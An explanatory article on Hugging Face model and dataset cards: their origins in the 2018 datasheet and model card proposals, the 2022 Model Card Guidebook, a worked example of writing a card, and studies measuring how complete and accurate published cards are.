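# Hugging Face model cards, dataset cards and the 2022 Model Card Guidebook

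## What the cards are and where the templates came from

Hugging Face is an American company that runs the Hub, the largest public website for sharing machine learning models and datasets. Every model and dataset on the Hub has its own repository, a folder of files with a record of all changes. The README.md file in a model repository is the model card, which describes the model's origin, intended uses, evaluation and limitations. The README.md file in a dataset repository is the dataset card, which covers the data's content, creation, licence and known problems. Hugging Face supplies templates for both. In 2022 Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell, of the company's science team, revised the model card template and published it with instructions and supporting research as the *Model Card Guidebook*.

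A model page shows the card as formatted text. The underlying file also has a metadata block at the top, between two rows of dashes. This block contains machine-readable fields in YAML, a plain-text notation for names and values. According to the Hub's documentation page *Model Cards*, the site uses these fields to display the licence, link to the training datasets and let users filter the list of models. If a model is a modified version of another, a field can also name that base model.

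The card for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has both parts. In the version preserved in Hugging Face's *Migrate model card from transformers-repo*, the metadata block has three entries: English as the language, one tag and the MIT licence. About 150 lines of text and code follow. They describe how GPT-2 learned by guessing the next word, and its training data, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Under limitations, the card prints the model's completions of two sentence openings. Those for "The White man worked as a" include "plumber" and "journalist", while one of the five for "The Black man worked as a" is "slave". Hugging Face staff wrote this text to supplement a card that OpenAI had published elsewhere, so the people who built a model don't always write its card on the Hub.

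Cards are also voluntary. Hugging Face recommends GPT-2's card as an example in *Building a model card*, a chapter of its online course, but tells readers they can publish a model without a card.

### Two proposals from 2018

The templates come from two 2018 research papers, both co-written by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each.

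The dataset proposal came first, in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need the datasheet because small imperfections in a part can matter a great deal in one circuit and hardly at all in another. They saw the same need for datasets, because a bias in the data can spread through a whole system, and someone who later picks up the dataset has no standard place to look for a warning.

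"Datasheets for Datasets" presents a questionnaire in seven groups, ordered by the stages of a dataset's life. The first two are motivation (who made the dataset, why, and who funded it) and composition (what one record contains, what is missing, and whether a reader could identify individuals). The third, collection, covers topics such as consent and crowdworkers' pay. The remaining groups are preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance, where the creators state who looks after the dataset and how they will announce corrections.

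Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the answers could still change the plan. They also opposed automating the process, because a form that software fills in doesn't prompt creators to reflect. They refined the questions over roughly a year, first by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets and then by testing the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues deleted that section and moved such questions to the stages where they arise. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. They did not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

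Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document for trained models, one or two pages long. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author, was then at Google and later co-wrote the Guidebook. The proposed card has nine sections:

- **Model details:** the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and a contact address.
- **Intended use:** the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
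- **Factors:** the groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments across which performance may vary.
- **Metrics:** the measures of performance, the decision thresholds and the uncertainty in the figures.
- **Evaluation data:** the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any preprocessing.
- **Training data:** the same details where possible, or at least how the data divides among the relevant groups.
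- **Quantitative analyses:** the results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them.
- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know, including gaps in the testing.

Much of this structure serves disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for different groups or conditions instead of as one average. Mitchell and colleagues argued for it with precedents from outside computing. Car makers began using crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results by age, race and gender.

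"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends testing models on combinations of groups, and it cites a failed 1976 lawsuit to show why. Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, and found no discrimination. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so checking by sex alone or by race alone would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a model's error rates can look acceptable for each sex and each race even when its error rate for Black women is high.

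"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, one of which documents a classifier that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. The card reports test results on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and splits them by gender and age. The four overall error rates lay between 4 and 14 percent at the chosen threshold. When the classifier labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more of the real smiles among men than among women. The paper concludes that the model might suit an application that picks out fun moments from a photo collection, but might not suit a diverse audience. The card rules out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only how a face looked. It also notes that CelebA sorts everyone as male or female and has no labels for race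 or skin type, although earlier research had found both to matter.

Most developers could not produce all of this without special effort. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that datasets suitable for disaggregated evaluation were not yet common. It also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, whatever template is used. It said standards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to become strict enough to prevent misleading cards, and recommended other checks alongside them, such as third-party audits.

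### How Hugging Face adapted the proposals

Dataset cards and model cards came to the Hub in different ways. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) described how they developed the dataset card template for Hugging Face's collection of language datasets. They started from the model card and the data statement, a scheme by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman for recording whose language a text dataset contains. They discussed datasheets only as earlier work.

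They began by identifying four groups that the documentation would involve or affect. The organisation sets the standard, the creators of a dataset write the card, and users read it to decide whether the data fits their purpose. The fourth group never handles the data but is affected by it, for instance when a company deploys a model trained on it. Hugging Face had an extra difficulty because the person who added a dataset to its collection was often a volunteer who had not necessarily made it, and so might not know enough to fill in the card.

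This analysis led to several design principles. The template asks for free text so that a dataset's author can explain the subjective choices involved in making it. Information has to be clear and easy to find because some readers know little about machine learning. McMillan-Major and colleagues tried a first version, which had eight sections, on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and asked their colleagues and the dataset's curators for comments. In the revision, they combined the material on people and processing under one heading, which opens with the reasons for creating the dataset. They also added prompts on personal data and social impact, and wrote a guide to go with the template.

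They meant the cards to be living documents that anyone in the community could improve, so they published the template with "More Information Needed" in every section to invite people to fill the gaps. As a result, a card can have all its headings in place but no information beneath them. Their own concerns were that outdated cards could mislead readers, that a documentation requirement would be hardest on inexperienced or poorly funded researchers, and that some developers might feel free to leave a known harm alone once they had described it.

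Hugging Face used to keep model cards with the code of Transformers, its software library, apart from the models they described. It moved them into the individual model repositories in December 2020, according to *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024). In its notice to users, *Model cards now live inside each huggingface.co model repo*, the company gave consistency, ease of use and scalability as its reasons.

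The move gave each model's owner control of its card, which they could now edit on the website like any other file. At first, anyone else had to suggest changes by writing a message and tagging the model's author, as Hugging Face asked in its forum post *About the Model cards category*. The company later added pull requests, which let anyone propose a change for the owner to accept or decline.

### The Guidebook of December 2022

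Hugging Face released the Guidebook on 20 December 2022, when the Hub held about 100,000 models. Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell wanted the model card to be a "boundary object", a single document that people with different backgrounds can use for their own purposes. They list developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and people affected by a model among its readers. They recognised that it would be hard for one document to serve them all, and called their work a "snapshot" of model cards at that time.

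The Guidebook has five parts. Two are the revised template and the annotated template, which adds instructions for each section. The instructions divide the writing among a developer, a project organizer and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or sociologist who can analyse how technology and society interact. One person may combine these roles. The third part is a card-writing tool that lets people complete the template without programming and share the sections among a team. The other two are a survey of existing documentation methods and a user study.

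Hugging Face's survey, *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools*, covers 16 methods, most of which come with a reusable template. Seven concern data, four concern models and methods, and five concern whole systems, which may combine several models and datasets. The categories overlap, and a system card may repeat much of what a model card contains. Many of the methods had appeared since 2018, and a model card could replace few of them. A card for one model, for example, cannot describe the behaviour of a product that combines several.

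To build the template, the team took the most-downloaded language models that had cards, noted which sections recurred, grouped sections that had similar content but different titles, and gave each group its most common heading. The Guidebook gives the size of this sample as roughly 100 models in one place and 200 in another. The team also drew on the card for BLOOM, an open multilingual language model from the BigScience research project.

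The advantage of this method is that card authors are more likely to accept headings they know. The drawback is that popular cards record what developers chose to disclose, and the team found that these cards largely lacked subsections on risks. A template based only on common practice would have repeated that omission, but the team gave bias, risks and limitations their own section. The focus on language models also limits the method, because the headings that recur in their cards may not be the ones that matter most for other models, such as a medical imaging model.

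### What eight users said

The team tested its draft structure on eight people and reported the results in Hugging Face's *User Studies*. The respondents were two machine learning engineers, a lawyer for technology and regulatory affairs, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a monetization lead, a policy manager who was also an AI researcher, and a research intern. They answered open questions, commented on three card formats, and ranked a card's sections both as readers and as authors.

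When asked what they needed to know about a model, three respondents mentioned its task or domain, two mentioned the training data or procedure, and two wanted code for using the model. Respondents also mentioned bias, limitations and the licence. The full answers in Hugging Face's *Appendix* show that users want licence information so they can tell whether they may legally use a model for a particular job. One respondent complained that customers need this information and generally do not have it. When asked what they disliked about model cards, another respondent said writing them.

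The plainest format did best with respondents. They found the existing card for DistilGPT2, a small language model, concise, complete and readable, though they disagreed about its collapsible sections. Most found an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face overwhelming, while a few liked it very much. Several also found a semi-interactive card by Ozoani overwhelming, but less so. Although there were few respondents, their reactions deserve some weight because they were critical of designs by the company's own staff, including one of the Guidebook's authors.

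The result that most influenced the later work concerns the section on bias, risks and limitations. People read this section second and would also write it second, but respondents agreed that it and the section on uses were the hardest to write.

This finding is weaker for reading than for difficulty. Hugging Face noted that respondents read the sections in nearly the same order as the questionnaire listed them, so the second-place ranking for reading may be partly due to that order. The company reported no similar effect for difficulty.

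Eight people are enough to expose a confusing layout or suggest a problem worth studying, but far too few to measure how common an opinion is. Even if they had been a random sample of card readers, three answers out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 9 and 76 percent. They were not a random sample. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, call the work "Hugging Face's internal user study", and judging by their job titles, none of the participants spoke for the people affected by a model's decisions, one of the audiences the Guidebook was meant to serve. Liang and colleagues cited the finding on difficulty as a reason to examine the limitations and uses sections of published cards. That is a sensible use of the finding, but not independent confirmation of it, since Rajani and Ozoani both co-wrote the paper.

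To address the difficulty, Hugging Face's tool offers default text for the section on bias, risks and limitations, based on frequently used passages in the cards of popular models of the same type. The team hoped this would help newcomers write a first card and encourage experienced authors to add more. It reported that the number of cards rose as a result, but gave no figures. The approach is in tension with the view of Gebru and colleagues, who wanted documentation to make people stop and think, because an author can accept the suggested text without thinking about the risks.

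## How to fill in a model card and a dataset card

Suppose a housing association has built a model that sorts tenants' messages into urgent and routine repairs. It fine-tuned an existing language model, which means it trained that model further on its own examples. It now wants to publish the new model on the Hub as "repair-triage". Any author would go through the same steps.

### Who writes which part

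Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* assigns sections of the card to the Guidebook's three roles. The developer, who writes the code and runs the training, has to describe the training procedure and technical specifications and supply the test results. The sociotechnic has to write about bias and risks, and can help list unsuitable uses. The project organizer has to write the model details and intended uses, and is the person readers contact about corrections.

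Some parts need more than one of these people. The section on bias, risks and limitations needs the developer's help, because the developer usually knows most about the limitations. At the housing association, the engineer might know that the model does badly on long messages, and a tenants' adviser might know which tenants tend to write them. Hugging Face also recommends that the developer choose the test data, factors and metrics with the other two. A developer working alone has to write all of the section on bias, risks and limitations, which the Guidebook's respondents found hardest.

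### The metadata block

The easiest way to fill in the metadata block is a form on the model's page, which can complete many entries automatically. The form doesn't cover every field, so authors sometimes have to edit the YAML text themselves. The block for repair-triage could look like this:

```yaml
---
language:
  - en
license: apache-2.0
pipeline_tag: text-classification
library_name: transformers
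base_model: example-lab/base-7b
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
  - example-housing/repair-messages
---
```

Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, a guide for authors who are about to publish a model, recommends most of these fields. They have the following effects on the Hub:

| Field | What the author enters | What the Hub does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `license` | A standard licence, or `other` with a name and link | Displays the licence and lets users filter by it |
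| `datasets` | The training datasets' names on the Hub | Links to them and lets users filter by them |
| `base_model` | The model or models this one is based on | Displays them and lists this model among their derivatives |
| `base_model_relation` | `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` or `merge` | Sorts the derivatives by type |
| `pipeline_tag` | The task, such as text classification | Lets users filter by task and selects the widget for trying the model |
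| `library_name` | The software that runs the model | Offers matching code and counts downloads |
| `new_version` | The name of a newer model | Shows a link to it on the old model's page |

The Hub can infer how a model relates to its base model, but authors can set the relation themselves. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that users load with the base model. A quantized version stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. A merge combines two or more models, and its author should list them all.

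Authors can't rely on the Hub to detect everything else automatically. It used to default to Hugging Face's Transformers library for a model that had a configuration file but nothing else to indicate its library. According to Hugging Face, it no longer does this for repositories created after August 2024, so their authors have to name the library. The dataset link works only for datasets on the Hub, so if the association keeps its tenants' messages private, it will have to describe them in the card's text.

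Test scores used to go in the same block, in a section called `model-index`. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a newer, simpler format, which the company still labels a work in progress. The author puts a small file in a folder named `.eval_results`. The file must list the benchmark dataset, the task within it and the score. It can also include details such as the date, a link to the source and notes on the set-up, such as whether the model could use tools. The score then appears on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard.

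Anyone can submit a score for someone else's model through a pull request, and the Hub labels the score "community" while the request is open. A "verified" label means the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI, an evaluation program. If a score doesn't have that label, readers have to trust whoever entered it.

Hugging Face's own examples are inconsistent, which could lead to errors. For GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the checklist uses the task name `diamond` and a score of 76.1, while the page on evaluation results uses `gpqa_diamond` and 0.412. The first score is a percentage and the second is a fraction. An author should look up the task's name in the benchmark's own settings file and check which scale its leaderboard uses. The format accepts only datasets that Hugging Face has approved as benchmarks, so the results of the association's own tests belong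 in the card's text.

### The text of a model card

The current template keeps most of the content that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, but arranges it differently:

| 2018 proposal | Current template |
|---|---|
| Model details | Model Details, Citation, Model Card Contact |
| Intended use | Uses |
| Factors, metrics, evaluation data | Testing Data, Factors & Metrics, within Evaluation |
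| Quantitative analyses | Results, within Evaluation |
| Training data | Training Details |
| Ethical considerations | Bias, Risks, and Limitations |
| Caveats and recommendations | Recommendations, within Bias, Risks, and Limitations |

The template adds sections on environmental impact, technical specifications and code for getting started. Its instructions recommend separate results for different groups but leave out the 2018 proposal's more demanding requests for results on combinations of groups, for decision thresholds and for the uncertainty in the figures.

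**Uses** has three parts. Direct use means using the model as it is, which for repair-triage would be sorting repair messages in English. Downstream use means fine-tuning it again or building it into a larger system, such as one that sends out plumbers. Out-of-scope use covers tasks the model will fail at and things people shouldn't do with it. The association might rule out sorting messages in other languages and ranking tenants by how much they complain. Licence terms don't belong in this section.

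The **Bias, Risks, and Limitations** section covers three kinds of problem. Hugging Face defines a bias as a stereotype or a difference in performance that affects some groups of people. A risk is a socially relevant problem that the model might cause, and a limitation is a likely way for it to fail that users can address by following the recommendations. If repair-triage missed urgent messages more often when people wrote in their second language, that would be a bias. A family waiting days for a gas leak to be fixed would be a risk, and poor results on long messages would be a limitation. According to the template, the three can be inseparable, so including a problem in the card matters more than choosing the right label for it.

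A first draft might say: "The model may struggle with long messages." A reader can't check that or act on it. A testable version would be:

> In our test, the model missed 36 of 200 urgent messages longer than 300 words (18 percent) and 48 of 800 shorter ones (6 percent). Staff should read all messages longer than 300 words themselves.

Someone else can now repeat the test, and another landlord can judge whether the problem matters for the messages it receives. The overall miss rate of 8.4 percent would have hidden the difference. A careful author would also state that, with only 200 long messages, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent.

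**Training Details** needs one or two sentences on the data, ideally with a link to a dataset card. Details of the training procedure, such as preprocessing and training time, are optional.

The **Evaluation** section supplies the figures in the rewritten limitation. In that limitation, message length is a factor and the share of urgent messages missed is a metric. Hugging Face advises authors to choose fairness metrics according to which errors would do more harm in use. For repair-triage, missing a gas leak is much worse than sending a plumber too early, so accuracy alone would be a poor metric. According to the template, authors most commonly use this section for overall benchmark scores.

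**Environmental Impact** has fields for the hardware, the hours used, the cloud provider, the region and the carbon emitted. If the association trained its model for 100 hours on eight chips that each draw 400 watts, the chips used 8 × 0.4 × 100 = 320 kWh. At 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the total is 128 kg, excluding cooling, the rest of the servers and any failed training runs. In a region where electricity generation releases 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour, the total would be only 16 kg. The author should write "100 hours on eight chips", because a reader who thought 100 hours was the chips' combined time would calculate only an eighth of the emissions.

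The metadata block can also hold an emissions figure. The checklist's example is 123.45 with no unit, so authors should look up the unit before entering their estimate.

The template marks the training procedure, downstream use, technical specifications, citation and glossary as optional. These include both sections for which it lists the developer as necessary, so an author can follow the template without explaining how the model was trained. The optional label makes little practical difference, since cards are voluntary.

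Since 2022 the company has also added an optional Societal Impact Assessment to the template. Its suggested questions include whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for non-consensual intimate imagery or violence. The checklist also recommends providing code that users can copy and run, creating a separate repository for each model variant, and testing all the code in a clean environment after publication.

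### The dataset card

If the association publishes an anonymised set of messages, it will also need a dataset card. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset card* describes the same process as for models: create the file, fill in the metadata form, import the template and complete it. The metadata can include the licence, language, size and task. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, the Hub uses this metadata for search and to display the licence. The Hub automatically detects whether the files contain text, images or another type of data, but the author can override this with a tag.

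Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Dataset Name*, a blank copy of the template, has five main sections:

- **Dataset Details:** who curated, funded and shared the dataset, its languages and licence, and links to its sources.
- **Uses:** direct and out-of-scope uses.
- **Dataset Structure:** how the data is organised.
- **Dataset Creation:** the reason for making it, how the creators collected and processed the data, who produced it, who annotated it, and whether it contains personal information.
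- **Bias, Risks, and Limitations:** known problems and recommendations.

Short sections for the citation, glossary, authors and contact details follow. Some dataset cards use an older Hugging Face template, which divides the structure section into data instances, fields and splits (the portions set aside for training and testing) and puts social impact and biases under "Considerations for Using the Data".

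The newer template covers much of what Gebru and colleagues asked about. Their questions on motivation match its parts on why the dataset was made and who funded it, and their questions on composition match its parts on structure and personal information. Other topics, including consent, crowdworkers' pay and maintenance plans, have no heading of their own. The closest it has to a maintenance plan is a contact address.

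The template also shortens the datasheet questions it keeps. The copy of the datasheet in mlr3fairness, a software package for checking models for unfairness, has a question about whether the creators observed the data directly, got it from people's own reports or inferred it from other data. If they did not observe it directly, another covers whether anyone verified it. The dataset card has one open field for collection and processing, which is quicker to fill in but makes it easy to leave out details the datasheet covers. For the repair messages, the association should say whether "urgent" was the tenant's own description, a staff member's judgement or a label added after the repair, because a model would learn something different from each.

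### Writing by hand, with a form or with a language model

An author writing a card by hand can import the template with one click and replace the placeholders. This takes the most time, but the author has to consider every section. Someone with many similar models can instead use Hugging Face's Python library, which builds cards from a template and a program's records.

Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool*, the web form released with the Guidebook, formats the card for authors. Most of its files date from its launch, and it has had only small repairs since, so authors who use it should compare the result with the current template. They should also rewrite its suggested text on bias and risks to fit their own model.

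Language models can do more of the writing. Hugging Face's checklist now offers an add-on that lets a coding agent upload a model and write its card and metadata. Three 2026 papers measured the quality of machine-written cards in different ways.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) removed the cards of 48 popular models and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the remaining files and any associated paper. In 26 of the 48 new cards, every section was correct. The other 22 had one to three sections with errors, such as a wrong dataset size or training setting. Some problems came from contradictions in the sources. For BLOOM, the configuration file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 entries and the paper gives 250,680.

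The 54 percent figure should be treated with some caution, because language models did the judging and one of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The judges checked whether the files supported each statement, so an error in the files could pass as correct. A card with gaps could also count as fully correct, and 41 of the 48 cards had no results for combinations of groups. A model's paper was the most useful source. When Toma and colleagues withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, none of the new cards explained the choice of training data. Repair-triage has no paper, so a generator would have little to work with.

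Rearranging an existing card is easier, and in this test people checked the results. An earlier Gemini model moved the text of the same 48 cards into a standard template and kept a median of 93.8 percent of the information, although it lost more than half of the information in one card. It added or misread something in about 10 percent of the subsections, most often those on intended users and ethical considerations. In ten cards it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section.

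Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, measured how much of a card a language model can fill in from a research paper alone. The best of ten models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, filled in 78.6 percent of the fields in the reference model cards and 70.2 percent of those in the reference dataset cards. These figures don't measure whether the entries were accurate. Language models also wrote the reference cards, and the same Qwen model selected the evidence for them, which may have given it an advantage. Coverage averaged below 50 percent for ethical considerations and maintenance. The paper recommends treating generated cards as drafts for people to check.

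*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to fill such gaps. It queries a paper repeatedly until it finds no new information, then completes blank fields using the cards of similar models. It never copies names or contact details from those cards, but it can infer intended uses and limitations from them. That is risky because one model's limitations may not apply to another, and nobody has tested whether they do.

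Two language models rated the system's dataset cards above cards prepared by human annotators, but two groups of human raters preferred the annotators' cards on all five measures of quality, for both models and datasets. One group gave the annotators' dataset cards an average score of 3.70 out of 5 and the system's 2.74. The 54 percent figure also depends on language models as judges, so this disagreement is another reason to be careful with it.

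The models tested in all three papers were weaker than today's, so current error rates are probably lower. But a language model still can't supply the result of a test that nobody ran. The association could reasonably let a model draft the technical sections and tidy the layout, if someone checks the numbers. Its staff should write the sections on uses, bias and risks from their own tests and knowledge of tenants.

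### Common errors

The most visible error is a placeholder that the author never replaced. Hugging Face's instructions for dataset cards allow "More Information Needed" when the author can't find the information. The template's default sentence under Recommendations, which says that users should be made aware of the dataset's risks, biases and limitations, is harder to spot because it looks like an answer. It appears in every card whose author left that section unchanged.

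Omitting the base model does more harm. If the association left out `base_model`, repair-triage might not appear among the derivatives of base-7b, and users would have no easy way to learn that it might share base-7b's known faults. Toma and colleagues had trouble selecting only original models because some cards didn't clearly name a base.

The licence can also conflict with the base model's. Suppose base-7b's licence forbids commercial use and the association enters `apache-2.0`, which permits it. The Hub will display Apache 2.0, and a company that filters by that licence will find repair-triage and may assume it can use the model commercially. The association should read the licence of the base model, or of every model in a merge, before choosing its own. If the right licence isn't on the Hub's list, the association can enter `other` and link to the full text.

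## How to tell whether a card is complete, and what studies have found

There are three ways to check a card, and each takes more work than the last. The first is to see whether the card exists, which a script can do for every model on the Hub. The second is to measure completeness, the share of recommended sections or fields that are filled in. A script can estimate this too, though often badly. The third is to judge whether the content is specific and correct, which requires someone to read the card and, to confirm a test result, run the model on the same data.

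The vague and the testable versions of repair-triage's limitation on long messages would both pass the first two checks. Only a person reading them would notice the difference, and that person would need the association's 1,000 urgent test messages to confirm the miss rates.

### Does a card exist?

In October 2022 Liang and colleagues counted 74,970 model repositories on the Hub, of which 32,111, or 42.8 percent, had a card. Their text also gives 44.2 percent, which doesn't match these counts. Models with cards received 90.5 percent of all downloads. Three months earlier, 39.6 percent of models and 28.5 percent of datasets had non-empty cards, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023).

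Checking whether a README file exists can mislead, because the file may be empty. For *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on the Hub in March 2023. They found README files in 14,011 of them, or 58 percent, but 6,578 of those files were empty. Only 7,433 datasets, or 31 percent, had a card with any content, though these datasets accounted for 95 percent of downloads.

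The result also depends on which models a study samples. Among repositories with at least three likes, Schölzel found that just under 90 percent had a card, and Toma and colleagues found one for 993 of the top 1,000 models. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing about the quality of a popular model's documentation from the fact that it has a card.

### Are the sections filled in?

Liang and colleagues searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that indicate each section, such as variants of "CO2" for environmental impact. They found large differences between sections:

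| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These percentages cover only models that had a card. Only about 7 percent of all models on the Hub had a limitations section. The environmental figure overstates how often authors wrote this section themselves, because 542 of the 639 sections contained standard text from two automated model-building tools. Someone had apparently written the section in the other 97 cards.

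For datasets, Yang and colleagues searched cards for the exact titles of the five main sections in Hugging Face's older template and checked whether each had any text under it. All five were filled in for 86.0 percent of the 100 most-downloaded datasets with cards, but for only 7.9 percent of those with no downloads. "Considerations for Using the Data", the section on social impact, biases and limitations, made up 2.1 percent of the text in the top 100 cards. A card can therefore pass this check with very little text about the data's problems.

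A more detailed checklist gives lower scores. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) scored selected datasets from Hugging Face and other sites on individual fields as well as sections. Very few scored above 50 percent, although the Hugging Face datasets had the highest average.

Counts based on titles and keywords can be too high or too low. They miss information under an unexpected heading, and headings vary widely. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed model documentation, including 100 Hugging Face cards, and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names, and evaluation information under 52.

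Keyword counts can also include headings with nothing useful below them. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sorted the sections of 378 model cards by hand. A heading for intended use appeared in 52.4 percent of the cards but had no content in 31 percent of all cards, so more than half of these headings were empty. More than half of the headings for training data were also empty. In 21.6 percent of the cards, the text under model details did not match the heading.

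The results also depend on which categories a study uses. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues used the section names from the 2018 proposal and found "Caveats and Recommendations" in 0.3 percent of their sample, or one card. Three months later, Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in 17.4 percent of cards. Card authors can't have changed their habits that quickly, so most of the difference must come from what each team counted.

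### What the 2026 scores measure

The largest recent measurement uses the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of a model's components, data, licences and documentation. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2.9 million models on the Hub and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 3 percent. They ran a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, on each model. It collects information from the repository, arranges it in a standard format and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.31.

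The score has five categories with different weights. The generator multiplies the share of fields present in each category by the points available:

| Category | Points available | Average share present | Average points | Highest share for any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 | 60% |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 | 85.5% |
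| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 | 50% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 | 100% |
| **Total** | **100** | | **57.00** | |

The generator then lowers the score for missing fields that it classifies as critical or important. The final average is about 5 percent below 57.0, which is consistent with nearly every model receiving the 5 percent penalty for lacking five or more important fields.

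Every model gets 20 points for the required fields, whatever its card contains, because the generator itself supplies these items, such as the file's format and serial number. A score of 54 therefore doesn't show that the average card is half complete.

Roughly 30 of the 43 points missing before penalties are equally uninformative, because practically no model earned them, and only the other 13 reflect differences between models. Nearly every model lost 12 points by scoring exactly 40 percent for metadata, because the generator almost never filled three of the five fields, including one for the model's degree of autonomy. No model got more than half of the 30 points for the model card, which accounts for another 15, and the limit of 85.5 percent on basic information accounts for about 3.

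The generator probably caused much of this shared loss. Seven model-card fields, including those for intended use, metrics and ethical considerations, were empty for all 97,940 models. This can't reflect the cards accurately, because Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90 percent of the 100 cards they studied. Only 211 of the generated files had a description beyond placeholder text.

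Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limited ability to extract information may affect which fields appear. They inspected 100 of the files by hand, but they checked the scores recorded in those files against the generator's own reports rather than the original cards, so they couldn't tell how much information the generator had missed. Until someone compares the files with the original cards, the 19.51 percent for model cards is better evidence of what this tool can extract than of what authors have written.

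The figures for licences and datasets are more credible because the Hub stores both as tags that a program can read directly. Of the models, 73.14 percent listed a licence and 39.35 percent listed a training dataset. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models, in which Pepe and colleagues found shares of 32 and 14 percent. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that authors have become better at documenting their models, since Erfan and colleagues left out the least-used models.

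Other evidence suggests that disclosure of training data has declined. Schölzel found that the share of liked models with dataset information in their metadata fell from 40 percent in 2021 and 2022 to about 30 percent in 2023. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Downloads also shifted from small text models towards large generative ones over time, so the decline doesn't show that individual developers have become more secretive.

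### Is the content specific and correct?

People can judge things a script can't, but they often disagree. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues first tried to rate how well documents described their models. The raters disagreed too much for their ratings to be reliable, so the team switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether particular information was present. They applied these to 132 documents, including 50 Hugging Face cards, only one of which discussed ethics or bias. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as GitHub documentation that didn't mention model cards.

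Two of their examples show that a yes-or-no question can miss large differences between cards. One Hugging Face card described a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", from which readers can learn that the model takes Dutch text but not whether it suits news, social media or speech. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images listed the conditions in which the model might fail, including poor light and objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Both cards give some information about suitable inputs, but only Nvidia's would help someone decide where to put a camera.

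For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators each checked 500 model cards for 39 elements and rated the information on each element as full, partial or absent. All the models classified the sentiment of text as positive, negative or neutral. In 96 percent of cases the card had no information on bias, risks and limitations, and in 68 percent it had none on training data. For 23 percent of the models, users couldn't tell which output label stood for which sentiment, so those models were hard to use.

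These were the 500 most-downloaded of the 1,207 sentiment models the team identified. The top 100 received more than 99.99 percent of the downloads, so the 96 percent figure mostly describes models that hardly anyone used.

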